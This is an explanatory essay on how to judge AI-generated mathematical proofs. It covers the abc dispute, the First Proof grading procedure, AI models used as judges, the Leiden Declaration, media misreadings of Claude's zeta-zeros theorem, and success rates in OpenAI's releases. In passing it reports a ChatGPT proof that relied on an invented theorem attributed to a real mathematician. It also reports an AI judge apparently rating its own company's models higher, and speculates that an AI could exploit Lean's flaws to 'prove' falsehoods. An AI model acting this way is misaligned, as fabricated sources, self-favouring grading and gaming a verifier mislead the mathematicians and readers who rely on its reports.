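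In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, presenting a proof of the abc conjecture. They rest on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which takes even specialists a long time to learn. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him. They concluded that the derivation of Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11 in the third paper fails. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. In 2021 a journal run by Mochizuki's institute published the papers. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision.

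Roughly, the disputed step compares two measurements of the same object, made in separate copies of ordinary arithmetic, to get an inequality that would imply the conjecture. Scholze and Stix argued that matching up the copies consistently requires a scaling factor so large that the inequality becomes useless.

A group at ZEN University in Japan has been trying to formalize the theory in Lean since 2023, and made the effort public in March 2026 as Project LANA. Mochizuki is also working on his own formalization. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification, and includes skeleton code for the disputed step.

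The LANA group gave an interim report on 17 July 2026. Many of its members cannot see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). The original papers call two calculations "tautologically equivalent" without making clear why. The group has suspended judgement because it does not know whether the proof has a gap or its members have not understood the theory deeply enough.

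People who accept that something is missing still disagree about what it is. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit reads the report as confirming Scholze and Stix, and concludes in *Various and Sundry* (2026) that the journal published a proof with a gap and that its refereeing failed. A commenter there, Wolfgang Keller, quotes passages in which the LANA group disagrees with Scholze and Stix. The group accepts that the scaling factor they describe would ruin the inequality, but thinks that Mochizuki's argument does not need it and depends instead on a different compatibility statement. That statement is "not manifestly false", but the group cannot prove it. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona agrees with Mochizuki that a suitable theory exists, but thinks Mochizuki's definitions are too weak to prove the existence of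 the many separate structures that his proof compares.

The number of experts on each side is weak evidence in this dispute. The mathematicians who know the theory best have spent years on it, and few people would do that if they thought it was broken, so this group is likely to lean towards belief. Most sceptics rely on Scholze and Stix and have not worked through the papers themselves. Woit calls his opinion non-expert and writes that the experts he used to consult have stopped engaging with the question. The strongest evidence against the proof is that after eight years nobody has written out the disputed step in a form that a neutral group can follow. The attempt to use Lean has not produced a verdict, but it has been useful because it forced the LANA group to state exactly what is missing.

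The conjecture may be proved another way. Lausson (2026), in *« C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres »*, reports that on 7 December Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to prove it and other major statements in number theory. He released 41 files, none of which contained a proof, so other mathematicians could not yet check the result. A proof by Alpöge would settle the conjecture but would not show whether Mochizuki's argument works.

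### How First Proof organised its judging

According to Nature, the second round of First Proof, in June 2026, was the first test to combine research-level questions that were absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians. The systems tested date from May 2026, so the scores are out of date, but the procedure is still a good model for judging AI proofs.

Before any system was tested, the organisers asked the contributors of the ten questions to describe in writing what was new in their own solution, how the proof worked and how difficult the problem was. A contributor who has written "this took us five months" cannot credibly say after seeing an AI solution that the problem was easy. The contributors also tried their questions on public models, under an arrangement that stopped the companies from keeping the data. The organisers dropped one candidate question because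 a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because an AI search found a paper that nearly contained the answer.

The organisers ran every system themselves, with no human help during the run and a limit of 24 hours. They labelled the solutions with random animal names so that referees did not know which system had written each one. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. They graded each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An error was minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone checking the correction.

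A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. ChatGPT received a single prompt for each question. The other three systems were programs, built by academic teams, that call public models many times.

| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
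| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten questions. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven basically right. ProofCouncil lost one question to technical faults, and technical faults also disrupted the Princeton run.

A solution could pass without being publishable. The organisers told referees to grade any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. ProofCouncil's solution to a question about paper Möbius bands passed although it borrowed from Richard Schwartz's published proof without citing it. A solution to a topology question also passed, although the referees agreed that it was correct but too badly written to publish.

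The statements written in advance were poor predictors of what the AI systems would find hard:

| Question | What the contributors wrote beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lattices | 4–5 months of serious effort by two people | 2 essentially flawless, 1 rejected |
| Equations with random noise | 4–5 weeks, with the right mix of people | 1 essentially flawless, 3 rejected |
| Metric geometry | about 2 weeks, at a third of working time | 4 rejected |
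| Topology | a few hours | 4 passed |
| Tropical geometry | within reach of an advanced graduate student | 1 major revisions, 3 rejected |

The people who contributed the tropical geometry question had given an AI system a 40–50% chance of verifying the hardest step, but no system verified it. The successful solution to the question about random noise took a different approach from the contributors' own and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. How long a problem takes people depends partly on what they know, so an AI system that has read far more can solve a problem that takes people five months more easily than one that takes them two weeks.

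The referees usually agreed about whether the mathematics was right. On the metric geometry question, all three referees of ChatGPT's solution noticed that it relied on a theorem the model had invented and attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the question. They disagreed more about how serious a flaw was. The referees of ProofCouncil's tropical geometry solution debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, because a fact missing from the proof was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. On the topology question, some referees thought ProofCouncil's solution was the closest to a mathematician's writing, while others preferred ChatGPT's. Mathematicians in the survey studies also disagreed about completeness and style.

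The contributors suggested the referees for their own questions. This helped to find competent referees but made them less independent. One referee of the Möbius solutions complained that the bibliography cited other authors' work but not the referee's own. The organisers added that readers could work out who this referee was.

### Other ratings, and AI systems as judges

Other groups have asked specialists to compare AI proofs with published work. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, built a system that uses several AI agents and tested it on 18 questions proposed by seven specialists. As far as the specialists knew, nobody had answered these questions. The system solved five. The specialists confirmed that all five proofs were original and judged three comparable in difficulty and scope to work in established specialist journals. They knew the area well, but they also had a reason to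 want the answers to their own questions to be valuable.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *RMA* that eight of their system's ten solutions to the second-round First Proof questions passed review by human experts, two more than the best system in the official test. But First Proof published the questions together with the human solutions on 10 June, so a later run lacks the official test's protection against systems seeing the solutions beforehand. Zhao and colleagues also warn that differences in budgets, models and evaluation limit such comparisons.

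Human referees are slow and few, so researchers also use AI models as judges. In An and colleagues' system, an AI verifier decides whether a proof is good enough to show a person. It accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the specialists agreed with all 17 verdicts. This is encouraging, but a verifier whose acceptances were wrong one time in ten would still get 17 in a row right about one time in six. The 17 agreements also don't measure how many good proofs the verifier rejected.

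Independence matters for AI judges too. An and colleagues first used the same model to write proofs and, in a separate conversation, to check them. The checker shared the writer's habits of reasoning and often missed subtle flaws. A more independent verification stage worked better, and their system can now use models from different companies for writing and checking.

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI models 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, none of which had a reference solution. Four models judged every answer, producing 2,296 reviews. The judges agreed that OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra was the best solver, but one judge credited it with solving 15 problems (18.3%) and two others with solving nine (11.0%).

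GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, gave the two OpenAI entrants, including itself, higher solve rates than any other judge did, and gave each of the five entrants from other companies a lower rate. GLM-5.3 received 1.2% from GPT-5.6-Sol and between 6.1% and 7.3% from the other judges. GPT-5.6-Sol may prefer arguments written in a style like its own, or it may be better at finding errors. It is unclear from the scores which explanation is right, because nobody has the correct answers to check them against.

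The AI judges disagreed even more about the value of unfinished work. Among attempts by the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Max that fell short of a solution, the share counted as substantial progress ranged from 60.0% to 90.7%, depending on the judge.

### Who chooses the judges

Companies that announce mathematical results decide which problems to publicise, which mathematicians to consult first and when to publish. The nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance disproof were free to criticise it, and some did, but readers heard from them because OpenAI had approached them.

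The volume and timing of releases also favour the companies. Five weeks after OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts, Xena noted that in many cases nobody had yet systematically run the tests needed to show what the accompanying Lean code proved.

First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI and was expecting money from Google.org. It spends the donations on preparing questions and on modest research funding for referees, but not on pay for its editors or directors. Contributors had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. The organisers also published the questions, solutions, referee reports and logs, which is a good safeguard because a reader who suspects a biased verdict can check the proof and the report.

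The field is too small to separate the people who judge AI systems completely from those who build them. First Proof tested a system from a UCLA team that Tao helped lead. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich helped build ProofCouncil and was in the group that drafted the best-known protest against how companies announce mathematical results.

Mathematicians have interests that can bias their judgment of AI results. A specialist may be tempted to call a favourite problem easy once an AI has solved it, or to call a result profound because it has suddenly made their neglected field famous.

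### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University. A smaller working group then wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union, which organises the field's main congress, has endorsed it, and the declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,443 names.

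The working group objects that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, on "market timelines" that leave no time for other mathematicians to judge them. It thinks this exaggerates what the tools did and undervalues the earlier human work behind them. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), a member of the group, adds that mass media and some scientific publications repeat the claims uncritically.

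The declaration asks different things of different people:

- Mathematicians should disclose the tools they used, take full responsibility for correctness and citations, and say so openly when they cannot trace the source of an idea.
- Credit should go to people and never to automated systems.
- Professional organisations should insist on publication in peer-reviewed venues. They might also require a human description of the central argument, or formal verification where appropriate.
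- Governments should consult experts, including mathematicians, before they rely on press releases, and should fund public alternatives to companies' technology.
- Companies that work with mathematicians should meet the same standards and let employees speak openly about corporate policy.

Gowers attended the Leiden meeting but did not sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he welcomes the document but doubts several of its assertions. The working group assumes that mathematicians have shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. Gowers replies that two mathematicians can judge a result, especially its significance, very differently without either being clearly wrong. The proof-appraisal studies support this. He also objects to the claim that credit must always go to people, because he thinks no human deserves credit for the solution to the unit distance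 problem.

He is not fond of the journal system either, and would welcome its collapse under a flood of AI papers if something better organised replaced it. He thinks that when one person gets a model to solve a problem in a single attempt and another explains the solution so that others can learn from it, the second should get most of the credit. He worries less than the working group about exaggerated announcements, because many people publicly point out the exaggeration.

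That reassurance is convincing for famous problems. Within a day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, people pointed out that the version without a force was still unsolved. The reassurance is less convincing for the hundreds of lesser results in OpenAI's October release, where only a few people may be able to judge each paper and perhaps none of them has the time. The working group is right that these results need papers, disclosure and referees, but Gowers is also right that referees will not always agree on what the results are worth.

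### New rules at a computer science conference

The programme committee of STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. The committee is therefore experimenting with new rules for the 2027 conference. An author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must come with a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

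The video tests whether at least one person understands the paper well enough to explain it, which is close to Tao's rule about expert-level talks. Public submissions let any specialist object, including those the committee would not have thought to ask. But reviewers see the authors' names, and the experiment with Gowers's name suggests that a famous name can make an uncertain argument look better.

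The rules have not solved the shortage of judges. The two previous editions each received about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

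## Why non-specialists misjudge these claims, and what they can check

Most people hear about AI mathematics through headlines, social media and company announcements. They cannot follow the proofs, and they rarely see more than a sentence or two of any expert's opinion. But a reader who knows little mathematics can avoid the most common mistakes by checking public documents.

### Fame and simple wording

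In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls hearing about Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11 and trying to prove it. He started with cubes, hoping to show that two consecutive cubes never differ by a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, which differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He found that repeated differences of *n*th powers always end in a constant, *n*!, which is 6 for cubes. He learned a lot from this but did not prove the theorem. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, and the general proof came only in the 1990s.

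A child could understand Fermat's Last Theorem, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Erdős problem 124 is about as easy to state, yet the AI proof of its printed version takes a few lines. The knowledge needed to understand a problem is a poor guide to the knowledge needed to solve it.

Fame is better evidence of difficulty, because some problems become famous after good mathematicians fail to solve them, but it can also mislead. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote a sceptical post about the unit distance result, a commenter who identified as a mathematician replied that the result was a big deal for OpenAI because the problem was famous, but that the solution was about as difficult as AI's solutions to obscure Erdős problems. The commenter was right to separate fame from difficulty, but the claim about the solution's difficulty is doubtful. Gowers, who had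 studied the proof, wrote that no earlier AI proof came close to its standard.

### Checking a proof and weighing it

Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, got a solution to an Erdős problem by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. Anyone can now obtain a proof this way, and with Lean they can often check it too. Neither step shows whether the result matters, though a successful check can make it seem to. To judge that, they would need to know what others had tried, which related questions the proof helps with, and whether an expert would have found it routine.

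### How expert opinions lose their conditions

In his post of 12 August 2026, Gowers called OpenAI's ten results "extraordinarily impressive" and wrote that language models can find proofs of difficult statements, not just counterexamples. He suspected that they did best on problems where making many attempts helps. According to The Next Web, The Decoder summarised the post by saying that top mathematicians called the models strong calculators but poor creative thinkers.

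The summary left out a date and a condition. Gowers opened by warning that the post would soon be of interest mainly as a record of early August 2026. He discussed problems on which humans might keep an advantage, but said this would happen "contrary to expectations (mine at least)". He also wrote that he was making no claims about what models would never do, and that they would probably clear the remaining hurdle quite soon. The Next Web complained that people had now reduced him to a sceptic twice in three weeks, the other occasion being his post on the Leiden Declaration. But its own headline, which contrasts counterexamples with proofs, could give a hurried reader much the same impression.

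Readers misunderstand irony even more. Aaronson titled his November post on the Riemann hypothesis "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", using a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021. He had to add a note because many people on social media scolded him for insulting the systems that had just proved it.

Experts who assess a new result carefully usually offer both praise and a reservation, and either is easy to quote without the other. A reader who sees only one can look for the other before deciding what the expert thinks.

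### "AI solved it" and "it was only a counterexample"

These two phrases mislead readers because each sounds like a complete verdict. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) covered the Jacobian counterexample under a headline about AI cracking "yet another century-old problem". The headline is true, but readers could not learn from it that the two-variable case is still open or that a mathematician had prompted the question.

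Some commenters on Marcus's post about the unit distance result reached the opposite verdict. One suggested "combinatorial brute force" as a better name for the model's patience, and another was reminded of someone who used a language model to recover a lost password by trying more than a trillion guesses. A recovered password opens only one account, but Quanta Magazine points out that techniques related to the unit distance construction solved other important problems within days. Calling the result a counterexample describes its logical form but omits these later uses.

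### What Claude proved about the zeros in August 2026

The zeta function has infinitely many nontrivial zeros, so mathematicians calculate what proportion of the zeros up to some height lie on the critical line, then ask what happens to that proportion as the height grows.

Mathematicians had slowly raised the proven minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line. Atle Selberg showed in 1942 that the share is greater than zero, Norman Levinson reached a third in 1974, and Brian Conrey passed two fifths in 1989. The record in 2020 was 5/12, reported in the news as 41.6%. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) proves that at least two thirds of the zeros are both on the line and simple, meaning not repeated.

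The argument grew out of one Hugh Montgomery published in 1973. He used the primes to calculate a total in which each simple zero counts 1 and each copy of a repeated zero counts at least 2. The total is at most about 4/3 per zero. It would be higher if more than a third of the zeros were repeated, so at least two thirds must be simple.

Montgomery had to assume the Riemann hypothesis, because zeros off the line might contribute negative amounts that cancel the extra contributions from repeated zeros. Later mathematicians showed that the calculation from the primes works without the assumption, but the negative amounts remained a problem. Claude arranged the contributions in a large table of numbers and proved an inequality about such tables. It shows that, apart from a negligible error, the total is at least 1 for every simple zero on the line plus 2 for every zero that is repeated or off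 the line. The calculation gives a total of 4/3 per zero, so at most a third of the zeros can be repeated or off the line. A better way of weighting the calculation lowers 4/3 to about 1.3275, which raises the minimum proportion of simple zeros on the line to 67.25%.

The paper has a section called "What the results are not". The method leaves open whether the remaining third of the zeros are on the line. Its ingredients also hold for certain other functions that do have zeros off the line, so an argument that used only these ingredients cannot prove the hypothesis, because it would also prove a false statement about those functions. The paper also puts the ceiling for a broad class of similar arguments at about 68.2%.

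### How the claim grew

The work began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, mostly with messages such as "keep going". Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two of these developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Most of the rest checked the arguments.

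Anthropic announced the result on 10 August. In the second paragraph of its post, it said that the attempt on the Riemann hypothesis "didn't succeed", and it added that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. One site then ran the headline *Anthropic's Unreleased Claude Model Achieves Breakthrough on Riemann Hypothesis*. The article correctly reported the percentages and that mathematicians and Lean had verified the proof. But they had verified a theorem about a proportion, so their checks did not support the headline.

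On 12 August, Howlett wrote in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. The headline is only indirect evidence that people believed AI had solved it, but it suggests the confusion was common enough to need correcting. Howlett thought the two problems sound so alike that it is "a bit misleading".

Even a correction could repeat the mistake in a milder form. A post of 13 August, *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026), said that AI was not about to solve the hypothesis, because the hypothesis requires 100% of the zeros to be on the line. It actually requires every zero to be on the line, which is a stronger condition, because 100% of an infinite set can still leave out infinitely many members. For example, only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are perfect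 squares, and only a million of the first trillion are, so the share of numbers that are not squares approaches 100% even though there are infinitely many squares.

Careful readers could tell the two claims apart without knowing any number theory, because the paper's title begins "More than two thirds" and the hypothesis is about all the zeros. TechSpot correctly told readers near the start that nobody had proved the hypothesis, "including Anthropic's Claude". In the November announcement of the real proof, by contrast, Alpöge said he believed he had "discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis", as quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

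The August result could also mislead people in the other direction. James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told Howlett that it seemed to provide the new idea the problem had needed, but that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis itself. He was talking about a method, and the Riemann proof that Alpöge released 102 days after Anthropic's August post used a different one. The Decoder wrote in August that the remaining Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for humans, but OpenAI solved the official Navier–Stokes problem in September.

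### Goldman's novice

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He defined an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and can use them to answer new questions. Someone with a reputation for expertise may not be an expert in this sense.

Goldman's novice has no opinions about the subject that are reliable enough to settle the matter. Goldman compared this person to a juror who did not see a crime but hears two witnesses describe it, and who can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) lists the five kinds of evidence Goldman proposed for judging experts: how well each one argues, whether other experts agree, what those qualified to assess experts think of them (credentials are the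 usual sign), what interests they have, and how often they have been right before.

Persuasive arguments are a poor guide for non-specialists judging claims about AI mathematics. Levy points out that a well-prepared speaker can outshine an expert who is not a skilled debater. Under Marcus's post, one commenter argued that if language models were general reasoning machines, they would have solved all the Erdős problems, but people can reason and have not solved them all either. Another commenter claimed, confidently and in detail, that mathematicians at OpenAI had probably tuned the model to the unit distance problem and then hidden the fact, but gave no evidence. Language models also write fluently whether or not they are right, so a novice learns little from how convincing an AI proof sounds.

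Agreement among experts is more useful, but Goldman warned that extra experts add nothing if they would have agreed with the first one whatever that person said. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle does not hold in general. For example, if students choose a teacher carefully and then believe everything the teacher tells them, their number is still some evidence that the teacher is good. A novice will find it harder to deal with Levy's objection that specialists have to rely on one another, and only a specialist can tell when they do so too much. Independent programs largely removed this difficulty for judging whether the Riemann proof is correct, but nothing has removed it for judging how important the proof is.

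Credentials help readers choose which judges to listen to, but an author's credentials help very little in judging a proof. Heegner was a schoolteacher, Price is an amateur, and an AI system wrote the August paper. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, took responsibility for communicating that paper, so readers can hold two people with relevant training to account.

AI companies have obvious financial interests, and critics can have interests too, since a writer known for scepticism risks embarrassment when AI succeeds. The best evidence here comes from people who admit something that does not help their case. In a September 2026 declaration criticising AI companies, 25 Fields Medallists accepted that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics" (text in Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). A novice has good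 reason to believe this because it comes from critics. Maynard's praise for Anthropic's August post as "remarkably restrained" is similarly useful because it came from outside the company.

AI has improved track records more than any other kind of evidence. On 20 November, Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, whereas several without one had. He used this as a reason to bet on the Riemann proof before the checks were complete. But he thought a determined AI could exploit flaws in Lean to prove something false, so the record is encouraging but not conclusive. Experts' past opinions are less useful, because an expert who was right about one spring's models may be wrong about the next spring's.

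Levy concludes that Goldman's tests help people extend trust they already have to new sources, but don't help someone with no trustworthy starting point decide whom to believe. Lean weakens that conclusion when the question is whether a theorem is true, because a novice can run the check, but not when the question is originality, difficulty or importance.

### Questions a layman can answer

Five questions can be answered from public sources, usually in less than an hour. For the August result, the answers were available within days.

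| Question | Where to look | The August 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the theorem state? | The title and abstract, and any section on limitations | At least two thirds of the zeros are simple and on the line |
| Who checked it, and what did they check? | The acknowledgements and the Lean files | Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the proof, and a Lean version passed Comparator |
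| Who outside the company has commented? | Named mathematicians in news reports and on blogs | Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper for Anthropic; Maynard and Sutherland spoke to Howlett |
| What was already known? | The paper's introduction | A minimum of 5/12 without assumptions, and Montgomery's two thirds for simple zeros if the hypothesis is true |
| How many attempts did it take? | The company's account of its method | 650 failed ideas before the successful session |

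The second question needs care because a company may publish several documents and have only one of them checked. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, Claude's account of its own working, carries a notice that nobody has independently verified its mathematics, whereas the paper itself was checked.

Gowers wrote in May that many of the early AI "solutions" to Erdős problems consisted of the model noticing an answer already in the literature. Asking the fourth question would have exposed these, as well as the confusion over GPT-5's ten problems in October 2025.

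Companies often do not answer the fifth question. On the day OpenAI published its ten results, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, noticed that the company had given no count of the failures. Anthropic's post on the zeros gives the number of failed ideas for one problem, but not the number of other problems its staff may have tried.

The answers cannot show how hard a problem was or whether a new method will work elsewhere. Outside comments tend to be about famous problems, so silence about an obscure result may mean only that the few people who could judge it have not read it. A literature search can miss an old paper, and specialists may not have examined the definitions behind a Lean certificate. The answers also do not support a forecast. Someone who had asked all five questions in August would have understood Claude's result correctly but could not have known that a proof of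 the hypothesis would follow in November.

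## How to measure the pace

Readers can often find out what an AI system proved, but rarely how many problems it failed to solve. Without that number, nobody can tell how fast AI is improving at mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on Tao's 2026 lecture, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The same announcement could describe a system that solved ten problems out of 20 or one that solved ten out of 10,000.

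A count of solved problems also treats every problem as equal, although some had defeated generations of specialists and others had hardly been read.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI also said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so readers could work out a success rate. The company claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

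| What to count | Number | Share of the problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems solved or advanced | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |

The model fully solved about one in 17 of the 4,000 problems and failed completely on about 90%. The release has nearly two manuscripts for each problem it covers, so dividing its 722 manuscripts by 4,000 gives 18%, twice the actual share of problems with a manuscript.

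Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of results had a complete Lean certificate. The Xena blog later reported that about 45% of papers, or roughly 325, had Lean code. Buzzard found that in about one in eight of the results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, so fewer papers have a machine-checked main result than either percentage suggests.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. That is 0.4% of the manuscripts, but it includes only errors that people found and OpenAI acted on within a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expected more errors to turn up. To estimate the error rate, referees would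 have to check a random sample in full, preferably from the 400 or so papers without Lean code.

The withdrawals also show that the results depend on one another. OpenAI's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results in the same release. One mistake can therefore invalidate several of the 372 successes, so they are not independent evidence.

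Leech and colleagues estimate the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. There were nearly 11 attempts for each problem solved or advanced, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. The estimate excludes the theorem that the zeros of the zeta function are at most 3/8 from the critical line, because OpenAI obtained it by a different procedure.

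The figure of 4,000 gives an overall failure rate, so Marcus (2026) went too far in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* when he wrote, "We know nothing about the failure rate." He was right that the procedure was obscure, since OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results and outsiders cannot run the model. TechSpot reports that an advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI helped assemble, asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, and that OpenAI declined.

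### The ten results of August

OpenAI's August set is "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. It is good evidence of what the model can do at its best, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds because it doesn't include the number of problems attempted.

theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, quoted "inside sources" who said that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten, a success rate of 2%. Nobody has confirmed this rumour. Even if it is true, the rise from 2% to October's 5.9% for full solutions would not measure two months of progress, because the 4,000 problems may have been easier on average than the 500.

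The cost figure is also easy to misread. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, and companies charge by the token.) Willison understood this as up to $2,000 for each problem, which would make the total up to ten times as large. Both figures exclude the failures and are based on the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the model that did the work costs about twice as much.

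Epoch AI's later experiments give an idea of how much failed attempts can add to the cost of a result. GPT-6 Astra, the model whose internal version produced the August results, solved five hard Erdős problems in pre-release tests. The cheapest successful attempt at each cost $405, $47, $154, $363 and $617, and a company could truthfully announce the total of $1,586. Including the failures and repeat attempts, the five solutions cost more than $220,000, about 140 times as much.

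OpenAI's claim of a decade without progress also proved unreliable. It depended on a judgement of what counts as progress, which the company made itself when it announced the results in August. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent published ideas without proper citation, and OpenAI then changed its wording. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that one of the two, on packing balls in many dimensions, had in effect plagiarised his research.

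### Counting Erdős problems

Google DeepMind has twice reported both how many Erdős problems its AI tried and how many it solved. In January 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a team led by DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 conjectures marked "open" on Bloom's website. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, a different DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars per problem.

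Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the agent worked through 353 formal statements, some of which were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine statements it settled belong to seven problems, and it clearly solved only four of those. Of the other three, one depended on the meaning of "density", one had a part still open, and the agent solved only a variant of the third. The agent's success rate is between about 1% and 2.5%, depending on how one counts.

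Hobbyists have solved many more problems, but nobody knows how many they tried. Barreto and his friend Liam Price gave AI models batches of problems, and thousands of other people may have done the same and posted nothing when the model failed.

The number of solved problems on Bloom's website is a poor guide to the pace. In the 20 months to the end of August 2025, before AI solved any of the problems that made headlines, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", about 5.5 a month. On 3 August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* gives 576 for 17 October, a rise of 11 in 75 days, or about 4.5 a month, even though OpenAI solved the official Navier–Stokes problem and posted its 722 manuscripts in that time.

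AI's ability did not fall in that time, so something else must have changed the count. Some of the 111 earlier changes recorded that old solutions had been rediscovered. Experts have also lost interest. Alon, who estimates that he solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, has stopped trying because he sees "no point anymore". And the obscure problems that were easy to clear up may have been running out.

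When Bloom started the list, he hoped modern techniques would solve the obscure questions and leave a core of difficult ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and were solved with modest effort by people or AI. Litt similarly suggested that well-known problems with short solutions may stay open because specialists have settled on a wrong belief.

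It is hard to tell how much attention a problem has had, because mathematicians rarely publish their failures either, so the total number of attempts is unknown, as it is for most AI attempts. Published partial results and personal testimony are signs that people tried. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that one of the August results settled a question he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, Häggström (2026) lists five results from the October release on percolation (the study of how randomly placed connections link up), on problems he had worked hard on without success in the 1990s and early 2000s. Lack of attention does not explain why these problems had stayed open.

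### Other yardsticks

Age, prize money, expected journal level and rankings by experts all try to give more credit for harder or more important problems.

| Yardstick | What it tracks | How it misleads, or how a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Number solved | Volume of work | Choose easy problems, count partial results and leave out failures |
| Years open | Time since somebody asked | Choose an old question that nobody worked on |
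| Prize money | What one person or institution thought the problem was worth | Aim at the easiest reading of the official wording |
| Journal level | What specialists think of the result | Ask friendly specialists, after the solution is known |
| Epoch AI's ranked problems | Success on problems that mathematicians rated beforehand | Spend far more on the public list than on other problems, or train on published solutions |

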